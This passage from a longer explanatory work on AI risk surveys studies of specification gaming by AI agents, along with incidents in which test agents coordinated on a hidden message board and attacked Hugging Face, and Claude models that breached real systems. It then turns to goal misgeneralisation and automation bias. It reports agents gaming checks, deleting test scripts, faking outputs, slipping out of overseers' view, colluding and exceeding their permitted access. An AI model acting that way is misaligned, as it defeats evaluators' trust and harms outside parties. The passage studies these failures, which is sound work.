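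In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such settings. In one, a customer-service model must give every customer a link to rate its performance, and it games the task if it leaves out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a model must summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file. The automatic check, which the model can see, covers only the format of its answers, so the model can pass by inventing a summary. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least occasionally in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most, and two of Anthropic's Claude models did so least.

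The researchers also looked at one possible cause of gaming, the training that produces *reasoning models*, which write out a line of thought before they answer. In this training, developers reward a language model for solving problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, one model had gone through more of this training than the other, which in some cases had gone through none. The model with more training gamed more often in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so 170 per cent more means 2.7 times as often. In the pair with the smallest increase, the starting model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of others. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the programming settings and by 43 per cent in the rest.

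This is good evidence that reasoning training increases gaming, but it is unclear why. Training may have rewarded similar tricks, or the habit of reasoning at length may be enough for models to notice them. Part of the increase also comes from greater competence, because some models without reasoning training could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

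Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text games such as Wordle and Battleship along with a set of files, some of which held the solution, a bug in the game's code or the opponent's private instructions. Software recorded whether a model exploited any of these, so the measurement did not depend on anyone's judgment of the model's behaviour. Across 12 models and 21 games, models did so in 17.2 per cent of runs on average, ranging from 8.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. They exploited bugs in 35 per cent of runs but tampered with an opponent's instructions in only 4 per cent. The game prompts did not forbid reading other files, so some of this may have been curiosity. But curiosity is a poor explanation for longer runs of Wordle, where a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

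The highest cheating rates come from *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), which tested nine agents in ten kinds of work, including mathematical research, creative writing and protein design. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work but contains a clue to a forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent in a contest has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and data attached to the photograph points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer does not count as cheating unless the agent tries to read the file. Overall rates ran from 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 47 per cent.

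These figures describe what agents do when honest work keeps failing. In the protein task, the checker accepts only sequences that the researchers planted, and in a jigsaw task, the checker rejects the correct number of pieces. Some of the acts counted as cheating are also mild, such as using code to crop an image in the jigsaw task, where the rules ban computation. So a rate of 78 per cent does not mean that an agent cheats that often on ordinary assignments.

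Rates were much lower in a setting closer to ordinary work. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models on a total of 2,800 tasks that involved administering a Linux computer. The study was mainly about attempts to gain power, but another AI model also judged whether each agent had gamed its task. The average gaming scores ranged from about 0.5 to 9 per cent. After 15 failed attempts to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested it. GPT-5 mini could not build a piece of database software, so it read the tests and made a fake program that gave the answers needed to pass. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest gaming score. It usually tried a hard task for four or five turns and then moved on, and it completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks, against 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 at its best. The gaming scores are less certain than the power-seeking results, because the human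 check on the AI judge covered only power-seeking.

### What lowers the rates

A plain reminder can help a great deal. Phan and colleagues repeated their tasks with one sentence added to the prompt, and four models responded very differently:

| Model | No reminder | "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 16 | 13 |
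| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 22 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 80 | 59 |

The figures are average cheating scores, rounded to the nearest per cent. When told to do their own work, GPT-6 Astra nearly stopped cheating, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated slightly more. Roth and colleagues found the same general pattern in their games, where forbidding exploits outright lowered the rate for every model they tried but did not bring it to zero. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost made little difference, although Claude and Gemini cheated less under the threat.

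Wording that has nothing to do with cheating can matter just as much. In a chess test, another researcher asked agents to show that they could beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence of the prompt to ask about the agent's ability against "other players". The share of games in which GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess engine fell from 90 to 15 per cent, and the share for Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 30 per cent to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the size of the change suggests that some of what researchers count as gaming is a response to an impossible or confusing request.

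Models also cheat less when they have an acceptable way to fail. In the empty-file setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not do. The rate of invented summaries then fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, where it was 7 per cent. A similar option worked less well in programming tasks where one of the tests required a wrong answer.

These remedies work best when the designer knows where the gap is. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could write a prompt against each exploit because they had planted it, and they expect such prompts to work less well in real use. Outside a laboratory, designers face the difficulty Marklund and colleagues described, because nobody can list every exploit beforehand.

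Developers can also reduce gaming from one model to the next. Across nine of CheatBench's ten categories, Claude Opus 5 cheated 49 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 11 per cent. The newer model never cheated on the writing, drawing, office, board-game or software tasks, but it still opened forbidden proofs in 62 per cent of the mathematical ones. The general trend had been towards more gaming. On a matched set of tasks, three more recent models found more of the planted clues than the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made more use of the ones they found.

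### When gaming spoils the measurement

People who decide how much authority to give an AI system rely on tests of what it can do, but a system that games those tests can make the results impossible to interpret. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR rates models by their *50 per cent time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need to do it. The test consists of over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

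GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result then depended on how METR scored such attempts:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's normal method, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then had no data.
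- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including test scores that OpenAI supplied, to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, since developers who catch obvious cheating would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. But it would worry more if a later model seemed to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The same doubt applies to any low score on a cheating benchmark. Phan and colleagues note that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

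### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, gaming led to a real attack. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. To find out what its models could do, the company ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

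Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. Stuck agents misused a shared service for installing software, first to leave one another messages and then to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, running their own code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, although copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

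The agents searched Hugging Face for records that might show how the scorer worked, apparently so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the hacking. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. METR concluded that understanding the scorer mattered more to the agents than finding solutions, though OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on agents looking up answers.

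OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check that the agents were trying to bypass. Many of them already had a flag that would have passed, so the attack could not improve their scores. The agents were gaming a specification they had misunderstood, so a test designer who considered only what would raise the score would not have predicted the attack.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop it:

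- **12 May:** During training, an agent leaves a first note for others in the shared service.
- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on call traced it to agents using a message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
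- **4 to 8 July:** Agents overload the shared service and it fails. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the board, and restarts its tests. By 8 July agents have made a new board.
- **11 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion.
- **19 July:** A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs. It connects them with Hugging Face the next day.

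OpenAI began stopping the runs eight days after the break-in, and almost eight weeks after its staff had first seen the behaviour. The company already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can be more than 100 times lower when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often a public product would do this, but better evidence about a developer's own tests, where new models run before anyone knows what they can do.

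The independent investigation had limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and covered only part of the period. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say no removal affected their conclusions except where the report notes it.

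### Would an AGI know what we meant?

Some critics think the idea of a literal-minded AGI is confused, because a machine able to run a national economy would surely know that the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did not want to go bankrupt. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made this objection in 2014 about a machine that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that such a machine would have to understand the world brilliantly yet disregard overwhelming evidence that its makers meant something else. He thought a system with a flaw this basic would reason badly about everything else too, and would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

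The usual reply is that a system can understand an intention without being motivated to follow it. A tax adviser may know exactly what a law was for and still recommend the loophole. Similarly, an AI system could predict that its designers would object to a plan and choose it anyway, if its training had rewarded results and given no weight to the objection. Designers might still manage to build an AGI that uses its understanding of people to do what they mean, but greater intelligence alone would not ensure this.

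Current systems provide some evidence for the reply. In one of CheatBench's protein tasks, which was meant to let a manager assess the agent's own ability, Claude Opus 5 found a colleague's submitted work after the checker had rejected seven of its designs. According to the summary of its reasoning, it concluded that using this work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look at the file, but its next command opened it. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Yet goal solution." Another held back until a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in. METR found that agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task.

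Agents in CheatBench often cheated even when they suspected a test of honesty. They cheated in 75 per cent of cases where they voiced this suspicion and 62 per cent of cases where they did not. This does not show that suspicion causes cheating, since an agent that finds the bait has more reason to be suspicious.

These cases show that a system can correctly describe what people want and then act against it. This refutes the strong form of the objection, that understanding guarantees good behaviour. The cases do not prove that a model "knew" something in the way a person does, because a model's written reasoning may not accurately record what produced its behaviour.

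Current models have some disposition to follow intentions they recognise. GPT-6 Astra's cheating score dropped from 47 to 3 per cent after two words of instruction, which would not have happened if understanding made no difference. A few agents in the Hugging Face incident also refused to take part, and one wrote that the others' activity was "clearly unethical. We won't." But this disposition is uneven and can give way when a task is hard or when other agents pressure them.

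### What gaming in tests implies for weightier decisions

The theorems of the previous section describe a system that maximizes its objective and depletes everything the objective omits. None of the experiments showed anything like that. Models took shortcuts to finish tasks, and the damage was usually a false test result. None of these systems was making decisions for a society. The attack on Hugging Face did harm outsiders, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on its products, and people stopped the attack. The incident had the first link and part of the second in the chain from error to catastrophe, and attempts to stop it failed for a time, but it came nowhere near destroying anyone's means of recovery.

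Measured rates of cheating cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe, because they depend on the prompt, the kind of task and even the software around the model. In CheatBench, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated at a rate of 42 per cent with Meta's own agent software and 97 per cent with a general-purpose alternative. Even a low rate might matter if a system made many decisions. An AI that gamed one allocation in 200, roughly the lowest rate in the SysAdmin tests, would game 5,000 in a million, and the harm would depend on what those decisions controlled.

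When Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models cheated more. The Hugging Face incident began with agents whose tasks were impossible. Governments and firms also set targets that cannot be met honestly. A health authority might order its AI system to bring the average wait for a bed below four hours when the region has too few beds. People in that position sometimes falsify the figures, and an AI system could do the same across every hospital at once. OpenAI now says it is training its models to recognise broken or impossible tasks and to stop or ask for clarification. That would help only if the authority were willing to hear that its target could not be met.

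## Mistakes by a system whose objective is sound

A health authority could give its AI system a complete objective and set only targets that its hospitals can meet, and the system could still send patients to the wrong beds. It might work from a false assumption about the hospital, face conditions that were absent from its training, or have learned a different goal from the one its trainers rewarded. It might also be erratic, handling one case well and an identical case badly the next day.

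### False beliefs about the situation

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reported six runs in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

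In the tests, a model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment. When the models came across real systems, they mostly took them for part of the exercise. Tests of this kind often include realistic details, so a target's realism did not show that it was real.

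The three models involved reacted differently as evidence built up that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. Software that it published ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model started with the same false belief, but found that its target had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

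Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits Mythos 5 and the research model better than Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising the truth. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it said it was discussing an independent review with METR.

The instructions failed to limit where the models could look, but they also contained a false statement, which Anthropic's staff believed too. Intelligence did not reliably keep the models from being misled by it. Mythos 5 was capable enough to see the correct explanation and also to find reasons for rejecting it. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just a test.

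A system can also lack information that nobody wrote down. Shah and colleagues point out that doctors and nurses often pass on important facts by word of mouth, so a system that reads only the digital records may make bad decisions. They expect similar problems inside AI systems that split a large task into many smaller ones. The part that works on a small task may lack information about the overall priorities, and the part that combines the results may lack information about how uncertain some of them are. They compare this to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when senior managers did not take the concerns of people below them seriously enough.

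### Conditions unlike those of training

Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that someone had staged them. Anthropic does not explain this inference, but it may be a small case of distributional shift. A model learns from text collected up to some earlier time, so it may treat a correct date as wrong.

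A system's own actions can also lead it into unfamiliar conditions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Every training example showed the correct next step from a point on the procedure's own path. In the test, each model had to continue from wherever its previous step had landed, so small errors could take it to points that the correct procedure would not have visited. The smaller models eventually could no longer follow the right path and stopped making progress, even though the objective was exact throughout.

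Something similar could happen to the health authority. Its system learned from records of hospitals run by people. After a month of slightly wrong allocations, the wards might hold a mix of patients not found in any of those records, and the system's decisions would then be less reliable than they were at first. Testing the system on the old records would not reveal this problem, because it had no part in filling the wards they describe.

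### A wrong goal learned from correct feedback

Trainers can reward exactly the right behaviour and still produce a system with the wrong goal, a problem called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system learns a goal that makes it behave as intended throughout training and safety testing but not once it is in use, and that this can happen even if people specify their own goal perfectly.

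Feedback can only distinguish between goals that lead to different actions in the training examples. Suppose a health authority correctly rewards its system for preventing deaths, and that in all the training records, patients with normal pulse, temperature and oxygen readings survived. A system that had learned to prevent deaths and one that had learned to keep readings normal would earn the same rewards. They would act differently only when faced with a new infection whose victims have normal readings until they collapse.

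If the system had a false belief about the infection, a doctor could tell it that these patients were dying, and it would move them to intensive care. If it had instead learned to pursue normal readings, the same message might change nothing, because the patients' readings would still be normal.

Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which trainers rewarded AI systems for minor dishonesty, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Some of the systems occasionally went further and altered the code that calculated their reward, without being trained to do so. This is only partly a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the feedback was faulty. In 2025, Shah and colleagues knew of some other examples, but none in which a system had acquired a long-term goal this way. They rated that possibility anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

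They also class goal misgeneralisation as misalignment rather than as a mistake, because the fault lies inside the system and a thorough examination of the system would reveal it. Finding a mistake, in their sense, also requires looking at the system's surroundings. The distinction matters less to the health authority at first, since in both cases it asked for the right thing and got the wrong decisions. It matters when the authority tries to correct the system, because better information will fix a mistake but not a misgeneralised goal.

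### Erratic failures and systematic ones

People who worry about misaligned AI usually picture a capable system that steadily pursues the wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues asked how much of the error in current models is consistent in this way and how much is random. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. *Variance* is how widely the answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so a score of 0 means the model fails in the same way every time, and a score near 1 means almost all its error comes from inconsistency.

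Hägele and colleagues calculated the parts in three ways and got similar results. One way uses squared distances. Suppose, for example, that a question has four options, A is correct, and a model commits fully to one option each time it answers.

| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
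| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, B once in ten | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The best model in the table has the highest error-incoherence, because it rarely fails and its failures don't fit its usual behaviour. The score describes the kind of error a model makes, but doesn't measure the amount.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and responded to questions about AI safety. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became.

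Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone might explain this. Hägele and colleagues tested this by dividing the attempts at each science question and software repair into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. Some questions may have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several others that need a long one. Wrong answers would then vary more in longer attempts, whichever model made them.

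Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In the experiment with small models that imitated a procedure, increasing the size reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning that the models got better at aiming for the right point sooner than at reaching it reliably.

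Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputed this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A system with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as almost wholly incoherent, yet RobertM saw no reason to trust it not to pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also argued that the small models in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, so their failure is little evidence about a very capable system with its own aims. RobertM read most of the other experiments as showing that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

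One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The team now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. It still considers the finding about long tasks its most robust, and RobertM largely does not dispute it. That finding also matters most for accidents, because an AGI in charge of a hospital network would carry out very long sequences of actions.

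The study gives no reason to worry less about faulty objectives. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives for them were not meaningfully wrong. Where an objective is poor, they expect greater capability to remove other sources of error, leaving mostly the error caused by the gap between the objective and what the designers intended.

Averaging can reduce random errors but not systematic ones. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers would remove about 97 per cent of the variance. The health authority could ask its system for advice about a patient 32 times before anyone acted, but it could not use averaging to correct an action taken only once, such as discharging the patient.

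### Why Google DeepMind ranks mistakes low

Shah and colleagues treat mistakes as one of four areas of risk, alongside misuse, misalignment and structural risks. They call a harmful output a mistake if the system did not know that it would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. Their example is a system that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The definition also requires that the user did not want the harm, and that the harm follows from a fairly short sequence of outputs, so that the social setting stays much the same.

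They doubt that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm, partly because ordinary safety engineering has a good record. They also argue that wherever people might misuse a system, its defences have to withstand a deliberate attacker, and defences that strong should also stop an innocent error.

They make two exceptions. The first is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. They suggest this could have happened with "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, if scientists had not already warned about it. The second is military use, where competition might push countries to deploy AI despite extreme stakes.

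The argument about defences is weaker for a system that is authorised to make the decisions. Good security stops an outsider from redirecting a region's ambulances, but it lets the bed system redirect them, because that is the system's job. To block a bad order from the bed system, the authority would need to check what the order would do as well as who gave it.

The definition also limits the ranking to short sequences of outputs, so a system that makes small errors for ten years falls partly outside it. Shah and colleagues would count much of that harm as structural, because people would in principle have plenty of time to respond. But people might not respond, and the number of errors could be very large.

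### The arithmetic of scale

As Sienicki and Sienicki note, AI can be hard to control without surpassing people at everything. More limited systems can cause trouble if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. Suppose a country's AI systems make ten million decisions a day and get 99.99 per cent of them right. They still make 1,000 errors a day. If one in 10,000 of those errors is irreversible, the systems make about 37 irreversible errors a year.

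Testers would find it hard to establish beforehand that the rate was even that low. One irreversible error every ten days is one in 100 million decisions. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would have to watch about 300 million decisions, or 30 days of the whole country's decisions, without seeing an irreversible error.

Such a test would also be reliable only if conditions stayed the same. Suppose the systems make 10 million decisions a day, one in 100 of them on unusual cases, and are right 99.99 per cent of the time on ordinary cases but only 90 per cent on unusual ones. The ordinary cases then produce 990 errors a day and the unusual ones 10,000. Testing the systems only on ordinary cases would miss more than nine-tenths of the errors.

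Errors also add up within a single task. If a task has 100 steps and the system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task without a slip only 37 per cent of the time:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete a 100-step task 99 times in 100, a system would need to get each step right about 99.99 per cent of the time. A system that made a mistake on one step in 100, but noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, would complete about 90 per cent of such tasks.

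The figure of 37 per cent also depends on slips being independent. If the system failed at every step of one task in 100 and never slipped in the others, its average success rate per step would still be 99 per cent, but it would complete 99 tasks out of 100. An average error rate therefore doesn't show whether errors are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few.

The same reasoning applies to METR's 50 per cent time horizon. Success half the time may be good enough for a programmer who can run the program again, but nobody would let a system allocate hospital beds on that basis. Suppose a system has a time horizon of ten hours and an equal chance of a fatal slip in every minute of work. Its reliable range is then much shorter:

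| Required rate of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 hours |
| 80 per cent | 3.2 hours |
| 99 per cent | 9 minutes |
| 99.99 per cent | 5 seconds |

A real system might not follow this curve, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. But a long 50 per cent horizon doesn't mean a system is ready for work in which one failure in 100 would be unacceptable.

People make errors too, so 1,000 errors a day may be an improvement. If officials got one decision in 1,000 wrong, they would make 10,000 errors a day, and handing the work to AI would prevent 9,000 of them. If one error in 10,000 were irreversible in both cases, irreversible errors would fall from one a day to one every ten days. But officials, patients and colleagues catch some errors before they do lasting harm, and might catch fewer of the AI's. If that made one in 1,000 of the AI's errors irreversible,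 the country would be back to one irreversible error a day.

Judging which outcome is more likely would require error rates for people and AI systems on the same decisions, and data on how often someone corrects the errors. Hägele and colleagues did not collect these. Their comparison with people comes from a survey in which one group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings measure opinions rather than errors.

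Anthropic's tests provide a single example of people and AI making the same mistake. The staff of two companies and three AI models all believed that the machines were offline. One model realized during its run that they were online and stopped. The earliest breach was in April, and the staff found all three in late July, after the attack on Hugging Face gave them a reason to look.

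## How an AI system's decisions come to carry weight

A health authority would probably start by asking a new AI system for advice, then gradually put it in charge of every hospital bed in the region, for reasons that seemed good at each step. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of early writing on the subject, describes a gradual handover like this as one of two routes by which AGI could become a catastrophic risk. The other is a sudden jump in the number or intelligence of AGIs. As people rely on AGIs more, the AGIs make more of the decisions, and replacing them gets harder even if they no longer do what people want.

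Sotala and Yampolskiy think cost drives much of the shift to AGI. The AI of their time often needed major changes before it could take on a new task, whereas an AGI could learn the task without them. They also expect automation to lead to more automation. Once machines do the routine work, work that still needs flexible judgement makes up a growing share of the economy, so automating it becomes more profitable.

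People get further from each decision as this happens. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, a person *on the loop* monitors the system and handles exceptions, and a person *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall results. Hospital staff could go from approving each bed assignment to reading a monthly summary without anyone deciding to put the system in charge.

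### From advice to default

At first the bed system only makes suggestions, and a ward nurse decides. The nurse, or a doctor who knows the patient, can stop an error by ignoring a suggestion.

If the suggestions are usually good, entering them by hand wastes the nurse's time, so the authority lets the software book the suggested bed unless somebody objects. The same people can still stop an error, but now they have to object, and on a busy night they may not.

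The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer. Psychologists call this tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to discount evidence against it, *automation bias*.

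A good record can make people even less watchful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

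| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those cases right. The experiment does not show how often this happens in a real clinic, where the AI's error rate may be very different from 12 in 40 and the radiologists would know the product better.

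People who start following a machine's recommendations sometimes stop. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The judges had kept the power to depart from the tool's recommendations.

### Approval without checking

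Suppose the authority notices that nurses rarely object and appoints a reviewer to approve every allocation. The reviewer is allowed to reject any of them, but one who handles 400 in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. That is too little time to read a patient's notes, let alone ring the ward.

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues that an AI which only gives advice can end up in control because people may lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check its advice, especially once it has a reputation for being right. People may also follow the advice to avoid blame. Sotala borrows a point from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that bureaucrats often follow procedure to the letter so that nobody can hold them responsible for a mistake. Following an AI's recommendation would protect them even better. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive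 Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala imagines a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it.

Sotala did not test these arguments about incentives. Recent experiments have tested the narrower claim that people often accept bad advice from an AI even when they are free to reject it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored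 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have alone. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. The review also finds that having the AI explain its reasoning does not reliably help and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

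*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved about 46 per cent of the puzzles, while people with it solved 71 per cent when it was right and about 31 per cent when it was wrong (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. In the later experiments, rewards for correct answers and feedback on each puzzle improved performance overall, but faulty advice still lowered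 accuracy.

These numbers also show why an organisation might be pleased with the result. If the chatbot is right on a share p of the puzzles, people who have access to it will on average solve

71p + 31(1 − p) = 31 + 40p per cent

This is more than 46 per cent whenever p is above 0.375. Even a chatbot that was wrong on most puzzles could raise the average, because people don't always consult or follow it. A chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time would raise the average to 69 per cent. On the other 5 per cent of puzzles people would do worse than they do alone, but a manager who looked only at the average would see a large improvement and no reason to spend more on checking. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better chatbot as they treated this one. They would probably trust it more, which would improve their results on most puzzles and worsen them further on the rest.

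### Acting alone

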